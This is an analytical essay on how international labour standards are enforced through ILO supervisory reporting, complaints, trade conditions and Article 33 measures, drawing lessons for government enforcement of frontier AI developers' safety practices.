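# Trade sanctions or supervisory reporting: what labour standards show about enforcing AI safety

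## Two ways to enforce a standard: reporting and market access

International labour standards are rules on working life, such as a minimum age for employment or the right to join a union, that governments agree on and apply at home. Most come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919. What makes a government that has accepted a standard, or a company that has undertaken to follow one, comply when doing so costs money?

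Governments have mostly tried to enforce labour standards in two ways. One is supervisory reporting, in which a country or firm reports regularly to a body that can comment publicly but cannot impose penalties. The other is a market-access condition, under which a country or firm may sell its goods, or buy a key input, only if it meets the standard. Governments now face much the same choice over AI safety, where they have far less experience.

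### What the ILO is

The ILO has 187 member states. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), each member sends four delegates to a yearly Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The Conference adopts conventions, which are treaties on a single subject such as forced labour or hours of work. Each convention needs a two-thirds majority, and governments hold only half the votes, so they cannot pass one alone. The Conference had adopted 191 conventions by May 2024, according to *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law* (van Thiel, 2025).

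A convention adopted by the ILO's Conference binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it as a legal obligation. Every member must put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but that authority is free to refuse. States that ratify must put the convention into effect and report on how they have done so, and the Committee of Experts, a panel of jurists, examines their reports. Those that refuse need only report occasionally on their law and practice. In 1919 Britain proposed that conventions should bind all members as soon as the Conference adopted them. The other founders rejected this, according to Zandvliet's *Trade, investment and labour* (2019). Zandvliet traces the proposal to a fear of free-riders, since once one state has ratified a convention, its competitors may gain by not ratifying.

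### The fear of being undercut

That fear is much older than the ILO. In 1831 wool manufacturers in Scotland and the north of England objected to a proposal to limit work to eleven hours a day, ban night work for children and set a minimum age of nine. They said their prices would rise and foreign manufacturers would take their customers. Charles Hindley, a Member of Parliament who had supported the proposal, later answered that labour conditions were as proper a subject for a treaty as the slave trade. The ILO's founders put the same reasoning into the preamble of its constitution, where they called one nation's failure to adopt "humane conditions of labour" an obstacle to others that wished to improve their own.

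Labour standards pose what economists would call a collective action problem. According to Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, countries may prefer to protect their workers, but competition for trade and investment gives each a short-term reason to hold back. If each country expects the others to keep to a common standard, it can do the same without losing out to them. Each still has a reason to cheat, so the standard needs reliable monitoring and enforcement.

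An early treaty against white phosphorus in matches used both methods in a rough form. White phosphorus caused necrosis, the death of body tissue, among workers in match factories, and in 1906 fourteen states met in Berne to conclude a treaty against it. Japan had signalled that it would not ratify. Five other states then refused to sign, by Zandvliet's account, and only seven of the fourteen did. Those that joined had to ban the manufacture, import and sale of phosphorus matches, which closed their markets to phosphorus matches made elsewhere. They also agreed to report to one another on what they had done to carry out the treaty.

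Competition seems to have held governments back less than the reformers claimed. In eighteen states between 1880 and 1913, labour laws multiplied while the cost of trade fell, according to data that Zandvliet reproduces from the economic historians Huberman and Meissner. The earliest laws dealt with abuses so bad that the public would not wait for other countries to act. International coordination mattered more once reformers moved on to less shocking abuses. If that is right, undercutting is most dangerous for standards that are expensive and whose benefits voters cannot easily see.

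### Sanctions in 1919, 1946 and 1996

Before the First World War, states often used trade to press each other on labour conditions by threatening import restrictions or letting commercial treaties lapse. They also struck bargains. In 1904, France lowered its tariffs on Italian goods and promised equal treatment for Italian migrants, and in return Italy agreed to enforce a set of labour standards at home.

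The ILO's founders built something similar into the organisation. Its original articles, printed in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Procedure (Art. 400 to 420)*, let any member complain that another was failing to observe a convention both had ratified. The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, could then ask for a three-person commission of enquiry. The commission was to find the facts, recommend remedies and indicate which measures "of an economic character", if any, other governments would be justified in taking. The accused government could take the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which could also indicate such measures. If the government still did not comply in time, any other member could apply the measures indicated, but had to stop once a new enquiry found that the government had put matters right.

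No government ever used the ILO's trade sanctions. Van Thiel reports that members had sidelined the procedure by the early 1930s, partly because nobody knew how large the sanctions might be and some feared a general boycott. George Barnes, a British Labour minister, had argued in 1920 that the ILO should avoid coercion where it could because it needed as many member nations as possible. He expected national honour, public opinion and diplomacy to be enough in nearly every case. Later scholars largely forgot that the sanctions had existed, which is why Charnovitz (2019) called his study *The Lost History of the ILO's Trade Sanctions*.

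The procedure also covered only ratified conventions, so a state could escape all risk of sanctions by declining to ratify, and it faced no penalty for doing so. A market-access condition is harder to avoid because a country that refuses it loses access to the market.

In 1946 the members amended the constitution to remove the economic measures, with effect from April 1948. Under the present Article 33, if a state ignores a commission's recommendations, the Governing Body can propose that the Conference take whatever steps seem sensible to make the state comply. The article names no particular measures, so an individual member no longer has an approved list to act on. Howse (2005) noted in *Trade Policy and Labour Standards* that some commentators think the new wording is still broad enough to allow trade sanctions.

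Fifty years later, several rich countries tried to bring labour standards into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of trade among most states and can authorise a member to retaliate against another that breaks them. Khor, in *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin*, described dramatic battles at the 1996 ministers' conference in Singapore, where developing countries saw the new issues as a threat to their economic future. Cheap labour was one of the few advantages they had. In their declaration (WTO, 1996), ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but named the ILO as the body competent to handle them, and rejected the use of such standards for protectionism. According to the WTO's own account, the conference chairman added that the text did not put labour on the WTO's agenda. Ministers reaffirmed the declaration at Doha in 2001.

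Governments that wanted to tie trade to labour conditions therefore wrote labour clauses, which commit the parties to labour standards, into bilateral and regional trade agreements. They also attached conditions to the reduced tariffs they offered poorer countries. These arrangements have more force than the ILO's procedures, but Menashe warns that each enforcer may apply its own version of the standard to suit its own interests, when the original aim was a common standard. She also finds that trade agreements, company codes and courts increasingly draw on the ILO's norms and its supervisors' findings, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

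### Three levels of change

People who say that a mechanism "worked" may mean that it changed the law, the state's enforcement of the law, or the behaviour of employers. For example, a parliament might make it illegal to dismiss workers for organising a union, and the labour ministry might then hire inspectors and the courts begin to fine offenders. A particular factory might still dismiss organisers, and workers care about whether it stops. Here, a change in law means amended statutes, and a change in practice means that employers behave differently.

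In 1946, delegates to the ILO's Conference adopted a model clause for future conventions. Under it, national laws would name the people responsible for compliance, set adequate penalties and provide for inspection, and governments would include a survey of the inspection results in their annual reports. But as Bueno and Landau (2026) point out in *Enforcing Workers' Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*, all of the ILO's enforcement mechanisms address governments and none addresses companies, so the ILO can reach an employer only through a state.

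Ratification is a particularly poor measure of success. Some states ratify conventions that they lack the means to apply, which the scholar Ernest Landy called "empty ratifications". The economist Robert Flanagan argued that states usually ratify what they already do, so a ratifying country may have good conditions that the convention did not cause. Zandvliet notes that the convention may still make those conditions harder to reverse. In either case, the number of ratifications is weak evidence of change in workplaces, and van Thiel finds that high ratification of the ILO's most basic conventions has not necessarily meant fewer violations.

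### When a penalty is large enough

A simple inequality helps in comparing mechanisms. A party complies when

**c < p × q × L**

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that someone detects a breach, *q* the chance that a penalty follows once someone has detected it, and *L* the loss the party suffers if it loses access. The right-hand side is the expected loss from breaking the rule.

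Suppose a factory exports $80 million of clothing a year to a country that grants it a trade preference, meaning a tariff below the normal one, in this case by 2.5 percentage points. If the country withdraws the preference and the factory absorbs the whole increase to keep its customers, the factory loses $2 million a year. If *p* and *q* are each one half, *p* × *q* is 0.25 and the expected loss is $0.5 million. If decent conditions would cost the factory $1.2 million a year, it does better to ignore the standard. Now suppose the penalty is exclusion from the market, which would cost the factory $8 million in annual profit. The expected loss rises to $2 million, which is more than the cost of complying.

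On the same figures, better inspection could make up for a small penalty only up to a point. If the penalty is exclusion, *p* × *q* needs to exceed only 0.15. If it is loss of the tariff preference, *p* × *q* must exceed 0.6, which would require, for example, detection and punishment each to be nearly 80% likely. If the preference were worth less than 1.5% of the factory's exports, compliance would cost more than the penalty even if punishment were certain.

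I have assumed so far that the factory's own conduct decides whether it keeps its access, which is often false.

Countries usually lose trade preferences as a whole, so a single factory may lose the lower tariff even if it behaves well, or keep it even if it behaves badly. The inequality then applies to that country's government instead of the factory. *L* becomes the harm to the whole country's exports, and *c* includes the political damage from confronting employers. The rapid response mechanism in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement lets a government act against a single workplace, which puts the loss back on the employer.

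The cost of complying, *c*, also includes business lost to rivals that ignore the standard, so enforcing the standard against those rivals lowers *c* for everyone else.

Under supervisory reporting *L* is zero by definition, and the inequality predicts that no party will accept a costly standard. If reporting does change anything, it must work through things the formula omits:

- **Reputation.** Investors, buyers or other governments may think worse of a party that a respected body has criticised.
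- **Persuasion.** Officials may come to accept that the standard is right, or that their own law falls short of it.
- **Technical help.** The ILO's staff help governments to draft laws and improve inspection. A threat to exports does not supply a poor state with trained inspectors.
- **Domestic politics.** Governments must send copies of their ILO reports to national employers' and workers' organisations, which can dispute them and press for change at home.

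Some early evidence suggests that such influences matter. Fifteen states met in Berlin in 1890 and adopted voluntary resolutions on mines, Sunday work, and the labour of women and children. They also called for the publication of information on what each state had done. A year later, a British inquiry concluded that the conference had prompted some concrete improvements in legislation. But this was one government's judgement, made without a comparison to states that stayed away, and it covered changes in law rather than in practice.

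### The same choice for AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety practices, which aim to limit serious harm from those models, may include reporting incidents, guarding a model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy to run it), and testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

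AI safety is comparable to labour standards because the incentives are similar. Safety practices cost money and can delay a release, so a developer that adopts them may fall behind one that does not, and a government that requires them may fear harming its own industry. Governments can ask developers to report on their practices. They can also make safety practices a condition of selling AI in their markets or of obtaining compute, which a few states already have some experience withholding through export controls on chips.

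*L* in the inequality could be far larger for a frontier developer than for a clothing factory with a 2.5% tariff preference, since losing a major market or a supply of chips could threaten the developer's whole business. There are also only a few such companies to watch. But violations may be harder to detect, because much of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company before it sells anything. Timing also matters more, because an employer can reinstate a dismissed worker and pay the lost wages, but cutting off a developer's access later would not undo a catastrophe its model had already caused.

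## How ILO reporting and complaints work, and what they changed

The ILO supervises labour standards mainly through two committees. The Committee of Experts examines governments' reports. The Committee on Freedom of Association hears complaints, mostly from unions, that a government has violated workers' right to organise or to bargain collectively. Neither committee can fine a government or restrict its trade.

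### From questionnaire to public hearing

A government that has just ratified a convention fills in a detailed questionnaire on how its law and practice meet each provision. Shorter reports are then due every three years for the fundamental conventions (on subjects such as forced labour, child labour and union rights) and every six years for most others. In these, the government lists new legislation, answers the Committee's earlier comments and gives evidence of practice, such as inspection results and court decisions.

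National unions and employers' organisations can submit their own comments. If they write directly to the ILO, its staff forward the comments to the government so that it can reply before the Committee considers them. The Committee received 856 such comments in its latest round, which ended in December 2025, according to the ILO's *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026), the Arabic edition of the Committee's annual general report.

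The Governing Body appoints the Committee's twenty members in a personal capacity for three-year terms. One member is responsible for each group of conventions and drafts findings, and the full Committee then agrees on its comments by consensus. The Committee describes these comments as non-binding. Their influence depends on the quality of the reasoning and the members' independence.

When the Committee wants more information or has a technical point to raise, it sends the government a direct request. The ILO posts these requests online but leaves them out of the annual report. When a problem is serious, or a government has neglected its obligations for a long time, the Committee publishes an observation. In the latest round it made 1,025 direct requests and 613 observations. In another 228 cases it examined a report and had nothing to add.

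Publication leads to a hearing for a few states. Each June, government, employer and worker delegates to the ILO's Conference form a Committee on the Application of Standards, which picks a short list of cases from the published observations. Each government on the list explains itself to the delegates, who debate the case and adopt conclusions. The delegates may ask for more information or invite the government to accept a mission of ILO specialists. The Committee of Experts checks in its next round what the government has done. In 2025 the Conference committee reached conclusions on 24 cases, ten of which concerned Convention 87, on freedom of association, or Convention 98, on the right to organise and bargain collectively.

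The Committee of Experts can also single out a grave case by asking the government to give the Conference full details. It did so for three states ahead of the June 2026 session: Eritrea over forced labour, Mali over the worst forms of child labour, and Russia over freedom of association.

### Missing reports and cases of progress

All of this depends on governments sending their reports, and many do not.

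| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports due | 1,909 | 1,913 |
| Arrived by the 1 September deadline | 809 (42.4%) | 1,050 (54.9%) |
| Arrived by the end of the Committee's session | 1,405 (73.6%) | 1,417 (74.1%) |
| First reports on newly ratified conventions, received and due | 43 of 81 | 55 of 87 |

Governments reported much more punctually in 2025, but about a quarter of the reports still did not arrive. When a report is late, the Committee may have to postpone examining it to a later year. Ten countries had owed a first report for two years or more, so the Committee had no starting point for judging how they applied the convention.

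Lack of staff explains some of this. Syria, for example, cleared a ten-year backlog of more than 40 reports with the help of ILO officials. But Canada, Singapore and the United States, which have plenty of officials, were also among the governments that left all or most of the Committee's comments unanswered. The Committee's main response to persistent silence is the urgent appeal. If a government has owed a first report for three years, the Committee warns that it may examine the country without the report, using whatever public information it can find.

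The Committee counts the cases in which it notes progress "with satisfaction", meaning that a government has responded to its comments by changing the law or making a significant change in policy or practice. In the latest round there were 25 such cases across 24 countries. That is about one for every 25 observations, but the ratio is rough because a government may be acting on comments that are many years old. The Committee warns that satisfaction on one point does not mean that a country complies with the whole convention. The count also has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it how many of those governments would have acted anyway.

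The ILO is changing the system, partly to reduce paperwork. According to the ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026), governments had no regular reports due in 2026. From 2027 they will send one report on each of fifteen themes, such as child labour or wages, instead of one on each convention. Other governments will be able to read the information once the Committee has examined it, unless the sender restricts it. A drop in missing reports after 2027 will be hard to interpret, because the number of reports due will also have changed.

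### How a union brings a complaint

The Committee of Experts can do little for workers whose government has not ratified the relevant convention. The ILO created the Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951 to address this problem for union rights. A state accepts the principle of freedom of association when it joins the ILO, so a union can bring a complaint against any member. The United States, for example, has ratified neither Convention 87 nor Convention 98, and its law lets employers hire permanent replacements for strikers. *The Internationalization of Sources of Labor Law* (Brudney, 2017) lists permanent replacement among several conflicts between US law and the two conventions. The US government does not regularly report to the Committee of Experts on such matters, but an American union can still bring them to the Committee on Freedom of Association.

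National unions, employers' organisations, international federations and other governments can complain without the accused government's consent. Where a state controls its national unions, the committee accepts complaints from local ones. The committee has an independent chair and members drawn from governments, employers and workers. It first decides whether the complaint is admissible, then asks the government to answer the allegations. If the answer is incomplete, it may issue an interim report and ask again, often once a year. It eventually recommends a remedy to the Governing Body and continues to follow the case. It can also refer legal questions to the Committee of Experts, which took up referrals on six countries in its latest round.

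A case typically lasts two to three years. In *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, the Harvard political scientist Ma (2025) counts more than 3,000 complaints and reports that the committee closed fewer than 5% of them for inadequate evidence. Ma takes this as a sign that complainants are careful, since a union that exaggerates will find it harder to get its next complaint heard.

Ma's account of a complaint against China shows what the procedure can and cannot get from a government. China had ratified neither of the union-rights conventions and had taken little part in the ILO's work. In 1989, weeks after the violent suppression of that year's protests, the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions complained about the killing and detention of workers. An official at China's labour ministry replied that some of the committee's requests were "utterly unjustifiable". In private,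 he kept asking ILO staff what to do about the case. They advised him to send as much information as he could, because otherwise the committee would reach its conclusions without hearing the government's side.

By the time the case closed in 1992, the complaint had led China to supply the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them, which nobody outside the Chinese government had known. Human Rights Watch and the union confederation obtained the list and circulated it, and Ma says the list was instrumental in the release of many of the activists. Ma also links later cases to China's labour laws of 1994 and 2007. That link is weaker, because China was rewriting its economic law throughout those years for many other reasons. China also defended its single official union, the arrangement that freedom of association is meant to exclude.

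### Comparing the two committees

Ma's theory is that the source of the information matters, because a government has little reason to disclose how its police or employers treat union organisers. A body that relies on government reports will therefore see mostly statutes and ask for changes to them. Unions can describe what happens in a workplace, so a committee that hears from them can ask for specific changes in conduct, and other governments can see whether those changes are made.

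To test this, Ma assembled data on 177 states from 1985 to 2012. The outcome measure is an index of collective labour rights, on which a higher score means better protection. Earlier scholars built it from 37 possible violations. Of these, 21 concern law, such as a general ban on unions, and 16 concern practice, such as employers requiring workers to stay out of unions. Coders recorded a violation if they found it in any of three annual sources: the US State Department's human rights reports, the international union confederation's survey, or the ILO's own reports. Violations are weighted differently, so a general ban on unions has a weight of 10, while a rule that workers need official authorisation to join one has a weight of 1.

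For government reporting, Ma compared states that ratified both Convention 87 and Convention 98 with similar states that had not. Twenty-three states completed the pair during the period. Ma matched each of them with states that had the same ratification history up to that point and resembled it in past scores, income, trade, foreign investment, democracy and human rights, among other things. The estimate is a difference-in-differences:

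**effect = (ratifier's score after − ratifier's score before) − (matched states' score after − matched states' score before)**

Subtracting the matched states' change removes whatever would have happened to both groups anyway, if both were following the same trend. Ma averaged the result over the 23 ratifiers for the year of ratification and each of the next five years.

Scores for law rose in the first few years after ratification. Ma compares the size of the gain to the gap between US and Vietnamese labour laws around 2000. From the fourth year, the estimated gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on scores for practice was close to zero throughout.

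Ma's explanation for the fading effect on law, that a legislature can only reform a labour code so far, does not quite work. The formula compares each later year with the year before ratification, so a lasting reform should leave a lasting gap even without further reform. The estimates stayed positive, which suggests that they became less precise or that the other states were catching up.

Complaints needed a different method, because a state can have several running at once. Ma counted the committee's new reports on each country in each year and estimated:

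**change in score = β × (new reports in the previous year) + controls + country effect + year effect + error**

Here β is the change in a country's score that goes with one additional report. The year effect removes shocks common to all countries. Because the outcome is the change in score, the country effect removes each country's steady trend.

With the controls, one additional report was associated with a gain of 0.07 points in law and 0.11 points in practice. Without them, the estimate for law fell to 0.03 and could have been due to chance, while the estimate for practice barely changed. The finding on practice, which is the more surprising of the two, therefore depends less on the controls.

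Both effects are small. The average country faced about six complaints over the 28 years. If each complaint produced two or three reports, the total of about fifteen reports would add up to roughly one point in law and 1.7 in practice. A country gains one point by no longer requiring workers to get official authorisation before they join a union. That is a real improvement for the workers concerned, but much less than the ten points at stake in a general ban.

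### How far to trust the comparison

Ratification is an imperfect stand-in for reporting. A state that ratifies begins to report, but it also takes on a legal obligation that its own courts may apply, and it often ratifies as part of a larger bargain. Cambodia, Ma's case study for the Committee of Experts, ratified both conventions in 1999, a few months after a trade deal offered it larger US clothing quotas in return for respecting labour rights. Its score for law then rose well above that of a weighted combination of comparable countries, but its score for practice did not. Because the reporting and the quotas began at about the same time, it is hard to say which improved the law.

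Ma tries to rule out the trade deal as the explanation by looking at Canada and Mexico after the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, which had a side agreement on labour. Neither country's labour law improved. But the side agreement only obliged each country to enforce its existing laws, and Ma mentions no reward for improving them, so this comparison is a weak test of what Cambodia's quotas did.

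The contrast between the two committees is also less sharp than Ma's theory requires. Ma stresses that governments can choose which unions to consult about a report, or consult none, but unions and employers can bypass the government, and the 856 comments in the latest round show that they do. The Committee of Experts therefore now has a fair amount of the outside information that is supposed to change practice. The difference between the committees may have another cause, for example that a complaint names particular people whom a government can release or reinstate.

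Ma did test one alternative explanation, that governments might pay more attention to complaints because they are unexpected. Regular reports follow a schedule, while complaints respond to events. Ma therefore collected all 1,651 direct requests that the Committee of Experts issued on the two conventions in the period, since these are also sent as needed. The requests had little additional effect.

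The most serious difficulty is that the index's coders may have found violations in the complaint reports themselves. A country's score would then drop in the year of the report and recover the next year, when the old violation was no longer in the source, and the regression would count the recovery as progress. Ma removed every violation that appeared only in ILO documents and reran the shorter version of the analysis, which leaves out the last decade. The estimates shrank somewhat but remained statistically significant, though the one for practice was now significant only at the 10% level.

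That correction is not enough, because the union confederation that files complaints also publishes another of the index's sources. The same incident can therefore affect both the complaints and the index, even without any ILO document. Even with a fully independent index, the estimate could still be too high, because unions complain after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not an ILO committee has written a report. Ma's controls for country and year do not remove this pattern. Some of the gain in practice is probably real, as the Chinese releases suggest, but the true figure may well be lower than 0.11.

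### Why studies of ratification disagree

In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (2017), Peksen and Blanton studied seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011 and found that states that ratified them tended to respect workers' rights less. They suggest that ratification might even undercut those rights. By contrast, Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg found in *Compliance without Coercion* (2021) that the ILO's reports, and the public criticism that follows them, reduce severe restrictions on labour rights. Ma, who summarises their work, notes that they did not separate law from practice.

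The studies ask somewhat different questions, because a state can ratify and never face criticism. Ratification alone might do nothing, or even do harm, while public criticism helps. But most of the disagreement could also come from selection, meaning that states that ratify differ from those that do not in ways that affect their later scores.

Suppose that ratification has no effect, and that two kinds of government ratify. Reformers ratify because they are already improving, and their scores would have risen by 4 points anyway. Repressive governments ratify to please lenders or trading partners, and their scores would have fallen by 4 points anyway. The scores of states that do not ratify stay the same. If three-quarters of the ratifiers in a sample are reformers, a researcher will find that ratification is associated with a gain of 2 points. If only a quarter are, the researcher will find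 a loss of 2 points, even though the true effect is zero in both cases.

Both kinds of government exist, and the mix has probably changed over time. According to Ma, early ratifiers may have been more committed to labour rights for their own sake, while later ones worried more about their competitiveness. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), whom Ma cites, found that states were more likely to ratify when their economic partners had already done so. This pattern fits the fear of being undercut that led to the ILO's founding, but it also means that a country's ratification date reflects its trade as well as its intentions.

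Matching accounts for selection only to the extent that a government's record reflects its intentions. In Ma's data, the ratifiers' scores for law were already a little higher relative to the matched states three and four years before ratification. These differences could be due to chance, and Ma got similar results after dropping the countries with the best scores. But with only 23 ratifiers, a moderate difference between the groups could easily go undetected.

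Better monitoring can also lower a country's score even when working conditions have stayed the same or improved. A state that ratifies draws more attention from unions and foreign observers, who then find violations that previously went unrecorded. This effect would push the results toward Peksen and Blanton's finding.

Severe violators are the most likely to face public criticism, and they also have the most room to improve. Because of this selection problem, some of the improvement that Koliev and his colleagues found may be the same return to normal that complicates Ma's estimates.

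Brudney's evidence is less statistical. He examined changes in child labour and union rights in the Americas since about 1990, drawing on legislatures, courts and executive branches in more than twenty countries. He found substantial changes in law and smaller ones in practice. He was a member of the Committee of Experts at the time, though he wrote as an individual, and might be expected to view its work favourably.

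Brudney gives two reasons for the gap. Labour inspectors in Latin America tend to conciliate more and punish less than US inspectors. Governments also compete for exports, and one that wants to lower its labour costs can enforce the law less, which attracts less notice than repealing it. If so, supervision that concentrates on statutes may lead governments to evade standards through weak enforcement, which is harder for supervisors to see.

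Brudney does not credit the ILO's committees alone. Trade agreements that refer to ILO norms added separate pressure, and military governments gave way to elected ones over the same decades. His evidence therefore does little to show how much the ILO itself contributed. It does support Ma's finding that law changes first and practice may not follow. That is the best-supported finding in this literature, because Ma and Brudney used different methods and studied partly different countries, and the more favourable result from Koliev and his colleagues does not contradict it.

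### The dispute over the right to strike

Supervision without penalties also depends on members accepting the supervisor's interpretation of the rules. Convention 87 lets workers' organisations organise their activities and formulate their programmes. The Committee of Experts has long held that this includes a right to strike, although the convention never mentions strikes. From that interpretation it developed detailed views on when a government may restrict strikes.

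Employers' representatives at the ILO object that the convention contains no such right and that the Committee has no authority to add one. In 2012 they insisted on this so strongly that the delegates could not agree on a short list of cases, and no individual state's case was heard that year. The dispute was about one right under one convention, but it also stopped the hearings on forced labour and child labour.

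The ILO's constitution sends disputes over the meaning of a convention to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The Governing Body did not use this provision until November 2023, when it asked the court whether Convention 87 protects the right of workers and their organisations to strike. The employers argued that the Committee should have suspended its comments on strikes while the case was pending, to avoid appearing to influence it. According to the ILO, they also wanted governments, employers and workers to agree on a common approach as soon as the court had answered.

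The question was narrow, and the opinion the judges adopted on 21 May 2026, by ten votes to four, left most of the practical arguments open. The Governing Body had not asked which public employees a government may forbid to strike, which services count as essential, how much notice a union must give, or whether workers may strike over politics or in sympathy with others. It also had not asked how much weight a government must give the Committee's comments in general. Those questions return to the ILO's members, who had been unable to settle them before.

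The system's authority was in doubt for the fourteen years between the breakdown of 2012 and the court's opinion, which is a long time for a system that relies on authority alone.

### Outside enforcers and the ILO's findings

Critics have long called the ILO toothless. The legal scholar Brian Langille describes its supervision as "moral persuasion and, at most, public shaming", and argues that preventing a race to the bottom would take binding, enforceable law. If a state ignores a commission of enquiry, the ILO's last resort is action under Article 33, and even that depends on other governments to carry it out.

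Menashe replies that the critics should look for enforcement outside the ILO. Outside enforcers use the ILO's standards and findings even where no law obliges them to, which she explains by mutual expectations. Governments and companies want their competitors to follow the rules, and the ILO's rules are the ones most of them recognise. Investors and customers may stop taking a company's code of conduct seriously if it leaves out union rights.

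Her strongest examples come from courts. In *Demir v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights abandoned its 1970s case law and accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights protects collective bargaining. It relied partly on ILO standards, which it held were relevant whether or not the state had ratified them. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further. It drew on the opinions of the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association to define freedom of association, collective bargaining and the right to strike under binding treaties. The committees' opinions can therefore help determine legal obligations even though they are not themselves binding.

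Earlier company codes tended to cover wages, hours and safety but avoid union rights, which managers saw as a threat to their control. Menashe cites more recent research finding that codes refer more fully to ILO standards and that companies use the ILO's work for definitions and findings of fact.

There was a similar division of labour in Vietnam, where the European Union gave the government a reason to reform and the ILO advised it on what had to change. After Vietnam signed a trade agreement with the European Union in 2019, its government asked the ILO how to bring its union law into line with the agreement's labour provisions. According to Ma, ILO staff answered by drawing on their record of monitoring the country. A labour code followed in 2021 that let employees set up their own representative organisations for the first time.

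In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, the ILO's committees raise *p*, the chance that someone detects a breach, and leave others to impose *L*, the loss that follows. Menashe's evidence for this is mostly legal texts that cite the ILO, which doesn't show that employers behave differently. The arrangement also works only where a court has jurisdiction or a trading partner is willing to act. Workers in a country that is outside the jurisdiction of any regional court and sells little to markets that impose labour conditions can rely only on the committees' comments.

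## When the ILO asks its members to act against a state

The ILO has used Article 33, its last resort when a state ignores a commission of inquiry, three times: against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025.

### From complaint to Article 33

The procedure starts with a formal complaint that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the convention can file one, as can any delegate to the yearly Conference, including the workers' delegates. The Governing Body can also start the procedure on its own initiative.

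If the Governing Body appoints a commission, the commission takes evidence, visits the country if the government allows it, and publishes findings and recommendations. The government has three months to accept the recommendations or take the case to the International Court of Justice. Any measures the Governing Body later proposes under Article 33 go to the Conference as a resolution.

Such a resolution does not oblige anyone to impose sanctions, as the economist Jared Bissinger points out in Fulcrum's *The International Labour Organisation Has New Options to Push Myanmar’s Regime* (2025). Governments, employers' organisations and unions each decide for themselves what to do, and a member that does nothing faces no penalty.

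### Myanmar in 2000

In June 1996, 25 workers' delegates complained about forced labour in Myanmar, then under military rule. The government refused to let the commission in, so it interviewed victims and witnesses along the country's borders. The ILO's *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023) recounts what the commission reported in 1998. Two laws from 1907 let officials requisition labour, but the army routinely took workers without citing either law. Village heads received orders for a certain number of workers and told households to supply them. People built roads and railways, worked in army camps and carried soldiers' supplies. Those who refused risked extortion, beatings or murder.

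The commission recommended that the government amend the two laws, stop the practice and punish those responsible. In 1999 the government suspended the powers to requisition labour, but this did not change what the army did. In June 2000 the Conference therefore approved measures under Article 33, to take effect that November. It asked members to review their relations with Myanmar and ensure that these did not help sustain forced labour. In October, before the measures took effect, the government prohibited forced labour by all authorities, and the ban covered the army for the first time.

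Sanctions that members imposed because of the resolution are hard to find. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's trade preferences in 1997, and the United States had banned new investment there the same year. The US Congress banned imports from Myanmar in 2003 and cited the ILO's resolution among its reasons, but it acted just after an attack on the convoy of opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. Meanwhile, Thailand was buying growing amounts of Myanmar's gas.

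### Presence, sanctions and politics

At first, the new prohibition had "little if any impact", according to an ILO team that visited in 2001. The authorities had not prosecuted anyone for imposing forced labour, and victims were too afraid of reprisals to complain to the police. The team suggested appointing an independent person to whom victims could complain instead.

The ILO placed a liaison officer in Myanmar in 2002. A year later, three people who had been in contact with the ILO received death sentences for treason, which were commuted on appeal. The government later threatened to leave the organisation. In 2006 the Conference demanded a credible complaints procedure, and in February 2007 the government agreed to one. Anyone in Myanmar could report forced labour to the liaison officer, who assessed the complaint in confidence and passed credible cases to a government working group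 to investigate. The officer kept access to the complainant afterwards to check that nobody had retaliated. Few people complained at first, but more did as they learned of the procedure and came to trust it.

Richard Horsey, who worked for the ILO on forced labour in Myanmar for ten years, described the results in his 2011 book, *Ending Forced Labour in Myanmar*. In a review of the book, Mathieson (2013) credits the effort with a marked decline in mass forced labour in towns and the central heartland. Forced labour remained a serious problem in ethnic conflict areas.

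The decline that Horsey described cannot be attributed to Myanmar's political opening rather than to the ILO, because the opening began later, in 2011. The opening does help to explain what followed, including a 2011 law that allowed independent unions and a 2012 agreement that committed the defence ministry to ending forced labour by 2015. The Conference lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013.

Western sanctions are also a poor explanation of the improvement. Ending forced labour would not have been enough to lift the US import ban, because Congress also required progress towards democratic government. The EU's withdrawal of preferences did target forced labour, but the commission found the practice still widespread a year later. Sanctions applied to the whole country, while the improvement came mainly in places the liaison officer could reach. That pattern is only suggestive, since the army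 also needed fewer porters away from the fighting.

The ILO's presence did depend on another kind of pressure. According to Mathieson, military intelligence officers paid arrested farmers' fines before one Governing Body meeting to avoid a harsher report. BWI (2025), an international federation of construction workers' unions, argues that the Article 33 decisions of 2000 and 2006 strengthened the ILO's engagement. According to New Mandala's summary of his case in *Comments on forced labour in Myanmar*, Horsey favoured a calibrated mixture of pressure and "relentless engagement" over punishment. He was assessing his own work, but his view is compatible with BWI's. Most likely the threat of condemnation in Geneva won the ILO its access, and the complaints procedure then produced the changes in Myanmar.

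### Belarus in 2023

The ILO appointed a commission on Belarus in 2003. The commission reported the next year that the government interfered in unions and obstructed the registration of independent ones. The EU withdrew the country's trade preferences in 2007 because the government had not carried out the commission's recommendations.

Conditions in Belarus became much worse after the disputed 2020 presidential election. The authorities jailed union leaders and, according to the Belarusian labour news site Salidarnast, destroyed the independent union confederation after it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Scoop's *Belarus* reports that in March 2023 the Governing Body froze all cooperation with the country except work to carry out the commission's recommendations.

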